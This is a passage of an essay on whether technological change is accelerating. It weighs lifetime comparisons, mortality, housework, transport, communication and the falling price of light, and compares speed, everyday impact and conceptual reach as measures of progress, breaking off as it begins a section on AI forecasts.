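Productivity figures average over the whole economy, so they show little about which parts of daily life changed. Critics of accelerating change often compare two lifetimes instead, as Nordmann did with his grandmother's and his own. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, plastics, nuclear power, the computer, most vaccines and all antibiotics. In 1924 she became one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had mainly seen the growth of information technology. He considered the contraceptive pill just as important for culture, but pointed out that it wasn't improving at an accelerating rate. In his view, little had followed the moon landings, and biotechnology and nanotechnology hadn't affected his life.

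In a 2015 post on Econlib, the economist Scott Sumner described his grandmother, who was born in small-town Wisconsin in 1890, probably in a home without plumbing, electric light or a telephone. She died the week astronauts landed on the moon. Sumner, who was about to turn sixty, wrote that the only additions in his own lifetime were the internet and mobile phones. In *The limits to productivity growth*, the British economist John Kay imagines a woman who was born when Benjamin Disraeli was prime minister and lived to see Edward Heath in office. She would have seen cars and aircraft replace horses, and doctors find cures for most infectious diseases.

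### Problems with comparing lifetimes

Nordmann and Kay each compare a long life with a shorter period. Nordmann's grandmother lived for about eighty years, while he was about 52 when he wrote. Kay compares the past fifty years with the life of a woman who would have been at least ninety, since she lived from Disraeli's premiership, which ended in 1880, to Heath's, which began in 1970.

In these comparisons, an invention also counts toward the generation that saw it introduced, even if a later generation was the first to use it much. Nordmann counts the computer as part of his grandmother's life, although few people outside large organizations had used one by the 1960s.

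The way a list groups inventions matters too. One of Sumner's readers objected that the internet isn't a small change just because it fits in a single word. Kurzweil's milestone lists have the opposite bias, since they divide recent history more finely than the distant past. A reader who at first agreed with Nordmann's article changed his mind after listing around a hundred things that had changed since about 1957, including cash machines, pacemakers, MRI scans, container shipping and nearly painless dentistry. But a long list doesn't prove much, since someone could easily compile another hundred items for the decades before 1957, starting with zips, traffic lights and supermarkets.

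Using the same measures over two periods of nearly equal length avoids some of these problems. The United States has reasonable records for both 1900 to 1960 and 1960 to the present.

### Survival

Nordmann supports his case with one statistic, an 80% fall in child mortality in industrialized countries during his grandmother's lifetime. The figure is about right. According to *Infant Mortality in Europe* (1920), 15% to 25% of babies in the nineteenth century died in their first year, depending on the region, and the rate hardly improved until about 1901. FRED's *Infant Mortality Rate for the United States* puts the American rate at 2.6% in 1960. Going from 15% to 2.6% is a fall of 83%.

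Whether the inventions on Nordmann's list caused the fall in child deaths is less clear, because much of it came before antibiotics and most vaccines. *Reduction of Infantile Mortality* (1914) reports that the yearly death rate among New York children under five dropped from 96.5 per 1,000 in 1891 to 37.3 in 1913. These were the highest and lowest years in the series, but a 61% fall is too large to dismiss. Some people credited charity depots that supplied pasteurized milk, though the article expresses doubt that milk was the only cause. *Infant Mortality in Europe* attributes the wider decline to smaller families, better housing, education and public health work. The proposed causes include technologies, such as clean water and pasteurization, as well as social changes, such as smaller families.

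Infant mortality also kept falling at almost the same percentage rate after 1960. Official life tables imply that around 1900 about 124 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday. By 1960 the figure was 26, a fall of 79%. *Mortality in the United States, 2024* (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) puts it at about 5.5, another fall of 79%. If an 80% drop shows how much technology did for Nordmann's grandmother, then technology has done about as much since 1960.

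For parents, though, the first fall made a much bigger difference. It meant 98 fewer deaths for every 1,000 babies, while the second meant 20 fewer. For a couple with four children, each facing the average risk, the chance of losing at least one in infancy was about 41% in 1900, 10% in 1960 and 2% in 2024.

Large reductions in child mortality can't be repeated once the rate is low. Our World in Data's *Children in rich countries are much less likely to die* (2025) reports that child mortality in the European Union has fallen by 69% since 1990. Because the rate was only about 1% in 1990, even eliminating child deaths would have saved only about one child in every hundred. Smaller gains in lives saved therefore don't show that medical progress has slowed.

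Adults had more life expectancy left to gain. The table shows how many years of remaining life expectancy Americans gained at different ages, calculated from National Vital Statistics Reports' *Life expectancy, by age, race, and sex* (2019).

| Age | Gain from about 1900 to about 1960 (years) | Gain from about 1960 to 2016 (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 20.7 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| 35 | 6.6 | 6.9 |
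| 50 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| 65 | 2.5 | 5.1 |

Life expectancy rose far more for American babies in the earlier period, but from about age 35 upward it rose more after 1960, and at 65 it rose twice as much. This contradicts Nordmann's remark that deaths from cancer and stroke had continued "practically unabated". The age-adjusted US death rate from stroke had fallen by about three quarters between 1960 and the year he wrote, though he was closer to the truth about cancer.

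American figures may also understate what medicine has achieved since 1960. US life expectancy at birth reached a record 79 years in 2024, according to CDC's *U.S. Life Expectancy Hits Record High as Drug Overdose Deaths Decline* (2026), but life expectancy in most other developed countries was in the low to mid-80s, according to Scientific American.

### Water, heat and light at home

The strongest evidence for Nordmann's side comes from home life. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, Gordon describes how farm and urban working-class families lived in 1870. They carried cold water indoors in pails, warmed it over the fire and bathed in a tub in the kitchen, often the only heated room. Some people bathed once a month. Mothers and daughters sewed the women's clothes, and families spent half their budget on food.

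In 1880 no American home had electricity. By 1940 nearly all urban homes did, and 94% had running water and sewer pipes. More than 80% had indoor flush toilets, 58% had central heating and 56% had mechanical refrigerators. Gordon calls such houses "networked" because most were connected to electricity, gas, water, sewer and telephone lines.

These figures cover only towns and cities. In the country as a whole, the census found that about 45% of homes lacked complete plumbing in 1940 and about 17% did in 1960. Many families therefore got these improvements a generation later than Gordon's urban figures suggest, but most had them by 1960.

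Gordon argues that such changes could happen only once. A family can switch from candles to electric light only once, though it can keep getting better bulbs. Bulbs have kept improving quickly. A carbon-filament bulb of 1900 gave about 3 lumens of light per watt, an ordinary bulb of 1960 gave about 14, and a modern LED gives about 100. Efficiency rose nearly fivefold from 1900 to 1960 and has risen about sevenfold since. But replacing a 60-watt bulb with an equally bright 8-watt LED leaves the room looking much the same and saves only about $13 a year if the light is on for four hours a day.

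People may underrate older technologies because they take them for granted. Bob Seidensticker, in *Future Hype*, calls this the "birthday-present syndrome", after a child who forgets his other toys as soon as he unwraps a new one. He suggests spending a week in the woods without any technology to see whether you miss your laptop most. Many New Yorkers faced a similar test in 2012, when Hurricane Sandy cut off their lights, lifts, subways and refrigerators.

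In a 2012 paper quoted by the Bush Center, Gordon describes a similar choice that he has put to audiences. They can keep everything invented before 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop and running water, or keep everything invented since, including the iPhone and Facebook, but give up running water and indoor toilets. The choice is so easy that people laugh. However, it compares one of the most useful technologies in history with the inventions of a single decade. Few people would give up running water for everything invented between 1902 and 1912 either, although that decade falls within Gordon's "special century".

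### Did appliances save time?

Gordon writes that networked homes and modern appliances reduced the hours people spent on housework. The best time records suggest that most of the reduction came after most households had acquired the main appliances. Ramey (2010), in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, combined nearly every American time-use study since 1912. Women of prime working age spent only six fewer hours a week on housework and childcare in 1965 than in 1900. By 2005 they had cut another twelve hours, mostly between 1965 and 1975.

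Full-time housewives saved even less time in the first period. The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan writes in *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, that they worked about as many hours in 1960 and even 1980 as their mothers and grandmothers had between 1910 and 1930, typically fifty to sixty a week. So part of the later decline in housework among women as a whole probably came from women leaving full-time housekeeping for paid jobs. The pill, which US regulators approved in 1960, contributed to that change. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz found in 2002 that access to it helped more young women train for professional careers.

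Men took over some of the housework. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American women spent 2.4 hours a day on household activities in 2025, not counting childcare or shopping, and men spent 1.6. Ramey found that the average person, including children and old people, spent slightly more time on housework at the end of the twentieth century than at the beginning.

Time records don't measure how hard the work was. An hour spent loading a washing machine is much easier than an hour spent hauling water and scrubbing clothes on a board, so Gordon is right that the early machines removed much drudgery, even if they saved little time.

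Paid work follows his pattern more closely. Ramey estimates that the average man of prime working age worked 50 hours a week in 1900, 41 in 1940 and 37 in 2005, so the drop before 1940 was about twice as large as the drop after it. But weekly leisure for people aged 25 to 54 was about the same in 2005 as in 1900, because women did more paid work and men did more at home.

Ramey also compared Americans born in 1890 with those born in 1950, nearly the same generations as Nordmann's grandmother and Nordmann. Leisure took up 24% of the first group's lives and 25% of the second's. Total lifetime leisure still rose by almost half, because the second group could expect to live much longer.

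### Cars, trains and aircraft

In ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating—Because You’ve Been Watching Too Many TED Talks*, Robert Atkinson uses the early twentieth century to show how fast everyday surroundings could change. Americans had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 22 million in 1926, roughly one for every five people. Electric utilities produced 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 69 billion in 1926.

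Some of his other evidence is weaker. He writes that manufacturers made 84 million electrical household appliances in 1919. That would be more than three per household that year, when only about a third of homes had electricity, so the figure is probably a dollar value. He also lists the sewing machine among the inventions that transformed America between the late 1890s and the early 1920s, but according to Gordon it had reached the mass market by about 1870.

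Even the reliable figures don't show that change used to be faster. The number of registered vehicles doubled about every 2.3 years between 1900 and 1926. American mobile phone subscriptions rose from about 340,000 in 1985 to 208 million in 2005, doubling about every 2.2 years. A car probably changed its owner's life more than a mobile phone did, but growth rates can't measure importance.

Top travel speeds rose more before 1960 than after. In 1900 a fast train ran at about 60 miles an hour, and by 1960 a passenger could fly at nearly 600. Airliners have not become faster since. In *Slow Forward* (2006), David Bodanis describes flying to Silicon Valley on a Boeing 747, a design more than thirty years old, then using a credit card to rent a car that drove much like one from the 1980s. The blogger Matt Edgar wrote *The pace of change* on a train, on the line where the steam locomotive Mallard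 had reached 125 miles an hour in 1938.

However, speed records can be a poor guide to how most people travel. Mallard held that speed only briefly, on a downhill test run, while modern passenger trains on the same line run at 125 miles an hour every day. Airlines worldwide carried roughly 100 million passengers in 1960, when most people did not travel by jet, and more than 4 billion in 2024.

Cars have also changed in ways that a driver like Bodanis wouldn't notice. In 1960 about five people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, compared with about 1.2 in 2024. At the 1960 rate, 2024 traffic would have killed about 166,000 people instead of 39,000. Better cars, roads, laws and emergency care all contributed, so technology explains only part of the decline. Lifetime lists leave out this large improvement because it didn't come from a single invention.

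### Communication and information

Gordon agrees that progress since 1970 has been "dazzling" in entertainment, communication and information, but he calls these a narrow part of life. They fill much of the day, though they may be a narrow share of spending. Americans spent 5.2 hours a day on leisure and sports in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, more than a third of the time left after sleep and personal care. Many also spend their working hours at a computer. One of Sumner's readers estimated that three quarters of what he did while awake was radically different from what a similar person would have done in 1980.

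The biggest increase in the speed of news came before either period. In 1815 American and British soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans after negotiators had signed a peace treaty, because news of the treaty had not crossed the Atlantic. By the Civil War, Gordon notes, newspapers could report a battle's outcome within hours by telegraph. But telegrams were short and expensive, and few people could use them to keep in regular touch.

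Telephones changed that gradually. In 1900 there was about one for every 56 Americans, and by 1960 nearly four in five households had one. But long-distance calls were still expensive. In 1990 dollars, a three-minute call from New York to London cost about $245 in 1930, $46 in 1960 and $3 in 1990. Anyone with an internet connection can now make a video call at no extra charge.

Access to information improved even more in the later period. By 1960, radio and television had brought news into nearly every American home, but people could watch or listen only to what broadcasters chose. To look something up, they needed a newspaper, a reference book or a library. The reader who made the three-quarters estimate recalled that in 1996 an Australian football fan in London would still buy a Sunday newspaper to learn Saturday's scores; today he could watch the match on his phone.

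Bodanis reached a similar conclusion after watching the 1982 film *E.T.* with his children. At first he thought almost everything in it could have come from a film set in 2006, but he later conceded that the characters lived without mobile phones or email. In wealthy countries, many of the changes since 1960 involve what people do with their time and whom they can reach, so they haven't much changed how a kitchen or a street looks.

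### When the changes reached poorer countries

Gordon limits his "special century" to the United States, and Nordmann's statistic covers industrialized countries. Many of the same improvements came later elsewhere. Our World in Data estimates that one in five children born worldwide in 1960 died before the age of five. By 2015 the rate was 4.3%. According to *Global, regional, and national levels and trends*, the global rate has fallen by 60% since 1990, with falls of 74% in South Asia, 69% in Eastern and Southern Africa, and 42% in North America.

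Many of the people who benefited were using inventions from Nordmann's grandmother's lifetime. In 1974, when the World Health Organization began its worldwide immunization programme, fewer than 5% of infants in developing countries received routine vaccines. Andrew Shattock and colleagues estimated in 2024 that vaccination had saved 154 million lives since then. The measles vaccine, which American regulators licensed in 1963, saved about 60% of those lives. Electricity also spread late, reaching about 78% of the world's people by 2000 and 92% by 2023.

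For most of the world's population, clean water, vaccines and electric light arrived at the same time as mobile phones, or even later. These figures therefore don't support the conclusion that technology has changed people's lives less in recent decades. Nordmann could still fairly argue that they support his claim about which inventions matter most, since a grandmother in Ethiopia may have waited until the 1990s for inventions that his own grandmother had used decades earlier.

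Another of Sumner's readers suggested judging technologies by what people in poorer countries adopt first. India's 2011 census found that 63% of households had a telephone and 47% had a toilet on the premises. This complicates Gordon's choice between phones and plumbing, but it doesn't show that Indians valued phones more. A family can simply buy a cheap handset, but a flush toilet needs space, water and usually a sewer or septic tank.

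Mobile phones changed daily life in places that had few landlines. Robert Jensen found in 2007 that when mobile phones reached the coast of Kerala, in southern India, fishermen began calling ahead to find buyers. Their profits rose by about 8%, fish prices for consumers fell by about 4%, and fishermen no longer had to throw away unsold catches. Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated in 2016 that a service for sending money by phone had lifted about 2% of Kenyan households out of poverty.

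### Where generative AI fits so far

Generative AI has spread quickly, but most employees still don't use it at work every day. For most people it is not yet as constant a part of life as electric light or a phone. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues studied ChatGPT messages in 2025 and counted about 18 billion a week from 700 million users, or fewer than four a day per user. Over 70% of the messages were unrelated to work. Nearly 80% of conversations involved writing, practical guidance or looking for information.

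AI has so far mostly added to the area where the period since 1960 was already ahead. Time-use surveys are likely to miss part of its effect. The American survey records only a person's main activity, so someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe while making dinner counts as cooking.

AI has had less effect on the physical side of daily life. Atkinson complained that his smartphone couldn't drive his car, cook his meals or look after an elderly parent. Software can now drive cars in some cities. The driverless taxi company Waymo was giving 250,000 paid rides a week by April 2025, though Americans make hundreds of millions of trips every day. Cooking and caring for the elderly still depend almost entirely on people.

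## Is speed, everyday impact or conceptual reach the better measure of progress?

Kurzweil's charts and Nordmann's comparison with his grandmother lead to opposite conclusions partly because Kurzweil tracks how fast technologies improve, while Nordmann asks how much they changed people's lives. A technology can also matter because of its conceptual reach, meaning that the idea behind it may apply to many problems or lead people to attempt things nobody had considered.

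### When twice as fast isn't twice as useful

The main advantage of measuring speed is that it can prove a forecast wrong. Kurzweil's formula for computing per dollar missed the best chip of 2023 by a factor of about 80. Progress in general has no unit, so nobody could have calculated such an error for it. Measuring speed also lets us compare unrelated products, since the cost of either transistors or milk can fall by 10% a year.

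But usefulness may grow much more slowly than speed. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It's Accelerating* argues that a computer twice as fast isn't twice as valuable, because it mostly does the same things a little sooner. Suppose a web page takes four seconds to load. Doubling the computer's speed saves two seconds, the next doubling saves one, and the one after that saves half a second. All later doublings together can save only the remaining half second.

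Doubling a computer's speed sometimes matters far more than usual. In 1950 a team that included von Neumann made the first weather forecasts by computer. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute, so it was finished only when the period it covered was over. A machine twice as fast would have given people about 12 hours' warning.

Extra performance matters only if people have a use for it. Seidensticker calculates that a car that had improved as much as Intel's processors did between 1971 and 1995 would have a top speed of about Mach 700. No driver could use more than a tiny fraction of that speed, but programmers have kept finding uses for faster chips. A price-performance chart can't show this difference.

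### Why everyday impact is hard to pin down

Everyday impact is closer than speed or conceptual reach to what most people care about. It also corrects for the tendency to overrate technologies because they are new. Seidensticker writes, "Too often we mistake a new technology for an important one."

However, a technology's impact also depends on factors such as regulation and income. American regulators approved the contraceptive pill in 1960, but Japan didn't approve it until 1999, so for 39 years it had a major impact in one rich country and almost none in another. ITIF points out that the telephone arrived when most Americans were poor, so its slow spread may have been due more to low wages than to the telephone itself.

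A technology's impact also depends on what people would have used instead. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated what it would have cost to move America's 1890 freight by canal and wagon. He concluded that railways had added only a few per cent to national output, because the alternatives were better than other historians had assumed. Simply comparing life before and after the railways would have suggested a much larger effect.

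Lists of life-changing inventions usually leave out harms. According to Seidensticker, people credited the insecticide DDT with saving five million lives by 1950, and it helped cut malaria in India from 100 million cases a year to 15,000. But it also damaged the environment, and insects became resistant to it. Measuring DDT's net impact would require weighing cases of malaria against dead birds, and there is no agreed way to do that.

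Finally, inventions take time to affect everyday life. Kurzweil himself writes that people overestimate what technology can achieve in the short term because they leave out necessary details. A measure of everyday impact will therefore miss important inventions when they are new, which is when investors and governments most want to identify them.

### Ideas that solve other problems

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and one of the founders of quantum computing, makes an ambitious case for reach in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He applies the word to explanations rather than machines. According to *Reach*, a page of notes on the book, an explanation has reach if it solves problems that its creators weren't working on. Newton's theory of gravity, for example, explained the orbits of the planets, and engineers later used it to put satellites into orbit.

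Deutsch pays particular attention to what he calls a "jump to universality", when a system becomes able to handle everything of a certain kind. *The Beginning of Infinity*, Eliason's collection of extracts from the book, includes his example of numerals. A system that adds a new symbol for each larger quantity always has a highest symbol. In Roman numerals, the highest standard symbol is M, for 1,000, so a million takes a thousand Ms. Our ten digits can express any whole number because the value of a digit depends on its position.

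Alphabets made a similar jump, since a few dozen letters can spell words that nobody has coined yet. They also made movable type much more practical, because a printer needs only those few dozen letters. According to FEE, an American free-market think tank, Chinese uses about 40,000 characters, so making and sorting the type saved little labour. FEE goes too far in saying that movable type therefore didn't last in East Asia, since Korean printers used metal type for centuries.

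Deutsch's most important example is the computer. In a review that shares the title of Deutsch's book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, Berry (2011) explains that Deutsch dates the discovery to the 1930s, when Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing established that a single machine could perform any conceivable computation. Before that, an engineer with a new kind of problem might have had to build a new machine, but a universal computer needs only a new program. *Universality*, another set of notes, quotes Deutsch's speculation that the largest benefits of universality "come from its being useful for further innovation".

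Universality doesn't provide a scale for comparing technologies, though, because each universal system covers only its own domain. An alphabet can spell any word in a language, but it can't record a melody. To decide whether the alphabet or musical notation has more reach, we would still need to judge how much each domain matters.

### General-purpose technologies

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg developed a related idea that is easier to apply to products in *General purpose technologies: 'Engines of growth'?* (1995). A general-purpose technology spreads to many sectors, can be improved a great deal, and leads the industries that use it to develop their own inventions. They attributed its wide use to the generic function it performs. The steam engine, for instance, provided continuous rotary motion, which could drive a loom or a ship.

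This creates a feedback loop between the technology and its uses. A better steam engine makes it worthwhile to design new machines that run on steam, and the makers of those machines then buy more engines, which pays for further improvements. But each side receives only part of the benefit that its work brings to the other, so Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected both to invest too little and too late.

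An idea can have great reach in Deutsch's sense without being what economists call a general-purpose technology. The germ theory of disease explains thousands of illnesses and led to antiseptic surgery, safer water and new vaccines, but it isn't a product with a price or a performance curve.

The economists' account also helps explain the slow start in the productivity J-curve. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's model from *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, a new general-purpose technology becomes productive only once enough compatible equipment and methods exist.

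Even the best-known general-purpose technologies can be hard to rank. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) compared electricity with information technology in the United States and found that electricity was more broadly adopted, but information technology seemed technologically more "revolutionary".

### Measuring reach with patents

In 1997 Trajtenberg, Rebecca Henderson and Adam Jaffe proposed measuring a patent's generality by looking at which fields later cite it:

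$G = 1 - \sum_j s_j^2$

Here $s_j$ is the share of later citations to the patent that come from field $j$. If they all come from one field, $G$ is 0. If four of ten citations come from chemistry, three from computing and three from medicine, $G$ is 1 − (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09), or 0.66.

The result depends on how the patent office draws the boundaries between fields. If it split chemistry into two classes, with two of the four citations in each, the score would rise to 0.74, although nobody had found a new use for the invention. The score also depends on when researchers calculate it. If the first two citations both came from chemistry, the same patent would have scored 0 when it had only those two.

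Bronwyn Hall and Trajtenberg applied this measure and several others to 780 of the most cited US patents granted between 1967 and 1999. The twenty patents that stood out most were all in information and communications technology, and the leading ones concerned programming for internet transactions. This result is plausible, but the data end in the middle of the internet boom, when many companies were filing patents in that area.

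Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas (2004) studied patents from the 1920s and found that electrical inventions had lower generality scores than inventions in other fields. This is probably because patent citations are a poor measure of electricity's reach, rather than because electricity was less general than people think. Moser and Nicholas relied on citations from the 1970s onward, and by then electric power was so widely used that an inventor whose machine ran on it had no reason to cite a patent on it.

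Inventors' employers have also failed to recognize an invention's reach. Charles Townes, a co-inventor of the laser, recalled that Bell Labs' patent lawyers at first saw no reason to patent it, because light had never been important in telephone communication. Lasers now carry most of the world's long-distance calls and data through optical fibres. People may be able to tell game-changing technologies from hype only in retrospect, as a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Is technological change accelerating?* suspected.

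If Deutsch is right, more data wouldn't solve the problem, because his distinction between prediction and prophecy implies that nobody can foresee the effects of knowledge that doesn't exist yet. Berry recounts Deutsch's story of a friend in the 1970s who thought colour television would divide society, because its red phosphor needed the rare element europium and only some people could afford it. The friend didn't anticipate displays that worked differently. John Walker makes a similar argument about the origin of life in his review on Fourmilab. A chemist watching the early Earth could have predicted what the oceans would contain, but not that the first replicating cell would eventually lead to flowers and dinosaurs. A measure of reach can therefore rank old technologies better than new ones.

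Whether technologies with great reach appear to be arriving faster depends partly on how they are counted. In 2005 Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar listed 24 general-purpose technologies since the beginning of farming, dating four to the nineteenth century and seven to the twentieth. But the list has the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, since it gives writing a single entry but counts the computer and the internet separately. It also includes nanotechnology, which they expected to become general-purpose in the twenty-first century.

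### Artificial light by all three measures

Light is a good test case because people have always wanted it and its brightness can be measured. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) estimated the price of light from the Stone Age onward. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned firewood and sesame oil himself and measured their brightness with a light meter. He then calculated how long people had to work for a given amount of light.

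The unit of light is the lumen-hour. A candle gives about 13 lumens and an old 60-watt bulb about 860. The middle column of the table gives Nordhaus's estimates, as reported in Human Progress' *Lighting costs near nothing now*. The last column, calculated from these estimates, gives the work needed to light a 60-watt bulb, or the equivalent, for four hours.

| Date | Work for 1,000 lumen-hours | Work for one evening's light |
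|---|---|---|
| Stone Age (wood fire) | 58 hours | 200 hours |
| 1800 | 5.4 hours | 19 hours |
| 1900 | 0.22 hours | 45 minutes |
| 1992 | 0.00012 hours | 1.5 seconds |

Measured by speed, the fall in the price of light is a clear case of acceleration. The price in hours of work fell about 25-fold in the nineteenth century and about 1,800-fold between 1900 and 1992. It halved every 22 years in the earlier period and every eight and a half years in the later one, so the improvement was faster than exponential. Better lamps explain only part of the fall after 1900. The compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 produced about 23 times as much light per watt as a carbon-filament bulb of 1900, and the remaining factor of about 80 came mainly from cheaper electricity and higher wages.

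British records support Kurzweil's view that progress continues when one method replaces another. Our World in Data's *Light at Night* reports that candles became only about three times as efficient between 1700 and 1900, while switching from candles to gas and then to electricity brought much larger gains. Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom* reports that fuel and electricity became ten times cheaper between 1300 and 2000, while lighting became nearly 1,400 times more efficient. Nearly all of the fall in the price of lighting therefore came from better ways of turning energy into light.

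Measured by everyday impact, lighting improved more between 1800 and 1900 than it did afterwards. Over that century, the work needed to buy an evening of good light fell from 19 hours to 45 minutes, so the much faster progress after 1900 could save at most another 45 minutes. Hardly anyone in 1800 actually worked 19 hours to light a room, however. People used a candle or went to bed. AIER, an American economic research institute, reports that the average person used about 1,100 lumen-hours a year in 1800, equivalent to burning one candle for 14 minutes a day. By 2000 the figure was 13 million. A tenth of that would light a 60-watt bulb for four hours every evening, and reaching that level surely changed people's lives more than the further tenfold increase did.

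Most people also waited longer for electric light than the 1900 price suggests, because a household couldn't buy it until somebody had wired its street. Since then, lighting has kept improving quickly without changing much at home. In *An updated vignette of technology change for lighting*, the energy researcher Koomey compares two 700-lumen LED fittings, one that cost $50 in 2011 and one that cost $11 in 2023. At that rate the price halves about every five and a half years, faster than it did in the twentieth century.

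An assessment of impact should also subtract the harm that lighting did. Kerosene ended one reason for killing whales when it replaced whale oil in lamps, but it didn't save them. Whalers found other markets, and they killed more than twice as many sperm whales in the twentieth century as in the previous two combined. This contradicts Nordhaus's claim, in a programme broadcast by the American public radio station WFDD, that kerosene "saved the whales".

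Electric light in the 1880s was the most important step in lighting when measured by reach. Tallow candles had led to little except better candles. Edison's companies built power stations to sell light, and the same wires could later power motors, refrigerators and radios. While trying to improve his bulbs, Edison noticed that a current could cross the vacuum inside one. John Ambrose Fleming used this effect to make the first vacuum tube in 1904, and vacuum tubes later made electronic computers possible. Nobody could have predicted these developments in 1885 by comparing the light from gas lamps and electric bulbs.

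### What price indices missed

Nordhaus mainly wanted to test official statistics. Price indices usually track the price of goods rather than the price of the service they provide. Suppose a candle costs one penny and gives 10 lumen-hours of light, while a new lamp burns two pence worth of fuel and gives 100. Statisticians who switch from tracking candle prices to tracking lamp fuel prices may record no price change when they switch, even though light now costs a fifth as much.

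Nordhaus found that such omissions had led traditional indices to overstate the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the beginning of the nineteenth century. That is an error of more than 3.5% a year for nearly two centuries. Economists calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so they understated the growth in the output of light by the same factor.

We can't apply this factor to the whole economy, because bread and haircuts have changed far less than light has. The finding also gives limited support to the view that official figures understate recent progress in digital products, because statisticians were already missing huge gains in lighting well before the productivity slowdown of the 1970s.

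### Ranking printing, electricity, the pill and the smartphone

The same conflicts appear when we compare technologies. In the table, 1 is the highest rank. The speed ranks are based on rates of improvement, while the others are judgements that a reader could reasonably dispute.

| Technology | Speed of improvement | Everyday impact after about 20 years | Everyday impact by now | Range of problems |
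|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Electricity | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Contraceptive pill | 4 | 2 | 3= | 4 |
| Smartphone | 1 | 1 | 3= | 3 |

The smartphone improved much faster than electricity or printing. Apple said in 2016 that the processor in its latest iPhone was 120 times as fast as the one in the 2007 original, which is a doubling about every 16 months. The inflation-adjusted price of household electricity in the United States fell by roughly 5% a year between 1902 and 1960. The price of books fell by about two thirds between 1450 and 1500, or a little over 2% a year. Printing improved unevenly, and Seidensticker notes that it surged again in the early 1800s, when mechanized presses made books and magazines cheap.

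The pill comes last on speed of improvement because it had little room to improve at its main task. The first pills already prevented nearly all pregnancies in women who took them correctly, though manufacturers later lowered the dose of hormones, which reduced side effects. This shows a flaw in the measure, since a technology that works well from the start will always score badly, while one that starts out primitive can score well.

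A ranking by everyday impact depends on when it is made. Nineteen years after the first iPhone, about nine in ten American adults have a smartphone. More than six million American women were taking the pill within five years of its approval. By contrast, only about 8% of American homes had electricity in 1907, 25 years after Edison opened his first commercial power stations, and perhaps one European in ten could read twenty years after Gutenberg began printing books. An observer who judged each technology at that age would have ranked electricity and printing last, although they are the most important of the four.

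By now, electricity has changed daily life the most, since refrigerators, water pumps and smartphones all depend on it. Printing comes next because mass schooling, newspapers and modern science grew up around cheap printed text. The order of the smartphone and the contraceptive pill depends on whether we count users or measure how much each user's life changes. Billions of people use smartphones, while about 150 million women take the pill, but being able to decide when to have children affects a whole life. The economist Noah Smith would rank the smartphone higher. In *How technology has already changed the world in my lifetime* (Noahpinion, 2023), he writes that smartphones, social media and the internet have made the world of his childhood "almost totally unrecognizable".

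On reach, electricity ranks first because it can carry both energy and information. Printing has had more reach than anyone in the fifteenth century could have guessed, since chipmakers put circuits on silicon with a process descended from lithography, a printing technique of the 1790s. The smartphone is difficult to rank because its versatility comes from the universal computer inside it, and ITIF describes it as one more advance in computing platforms that had been evolving for decades. It ranks first if we credit it with everything a computer can do, but well below electricity if we count only what it added, such as a camera and a location sensor that people always carry.

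The contraceptive pill could rank differently on the two parts of conceptual reach. It ranks last in the table because using hormones to prevent ovulation solves a narrow range of problems. But the pill changed what many women could plan to do, including long professional training that a pregnancy might have interrupted. If technologies were ranked by the new aims they made realistic, the pill could come ahead of the smartphone.

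### Is one measure more basic than the others?

Deutsch would say that conceptual reach is the basic measure. He writes that all progress "has resulted from a single human activity", the search for good explanations. The history of vaccination gives this view some support. Edward Jenner introduced the smallpox vaccine in 1796 without knowing why it worked, and nobody produced a vaccine against another human disease until Louis Pasteur treated people for rabies in 1885. By then scientists had the germ theory of disease, which let them turn Jenner's single remedy into a general method, and more vaccines followed within a few years.

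The same history also counts against Deutsch, because smallpox vaccination saved many lives during the nearly ninety years when doctors had no good explanation of it. He could answer that Jenner's method was a conjecture that survived testing, but then almost any successful practice would count as a good explanation, and his claim would be much less informative.

Even if Deutsch is right about where progress comes from, reach isn't necessarily the best measure of it. Rain makes crops grow, but a farmer measures the harvest by weighing the grain. Everyday impact seems the more basic measure of which inventions have done most for people, since most people care about speed and reach for their eventual effect on human lives. But some people value understanding for its own sake, so reach matters to them even if it never leads to a useful product.

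Everyday impact is a poor guide for deciding what to develop next, because it arrives late and depends on laws and incomes. Evidence of conceptual reach is more useful for that purpose, even though it is uncertain. Max Roser, for example, argues in Our World in Data that AI is especially important because intelligence is the main driver of innovation, so a technology that supplies it could speed up work in every other field. An engineer who needs to know how much computing a budget will buy in three years should look only at speed.

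It therefore makes sense to treat speed, everyday impact and conceptual reach as measures of different things. This resolves some of the conflict between Kurzweil and his critics, since computing can improve very quickly while daily life changes less than it did for Nordmann's grandmother. Some conflict remains because Kurzweil also predicts that faster computing will transform medicine, manufacturing and ordinary life. That is a claim about how closely everyday impact follows speed, and for light, the connection weakened as the price approached zero.

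## What does the dispute imply for forecasts of AI?

Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that AI will reach human level by 2029. There are two separate arguments for expecting something like this soon. The first is that technology has been speeding up, so the next few decades should bring far more change than the last few. The second is that machines able to do AI research would build better machines, which would do the research even faster. This loop would be new, so it could begin even if technology had improved at a steady or falling rate until then.

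### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky separated these arguments in a 2007 essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*. He gave each school a modest claim and a bolder one. The table paraphrases these claims and adds a leading advocate of each school.

| School | Modest claim | Bolder claim |
|---|---|---|
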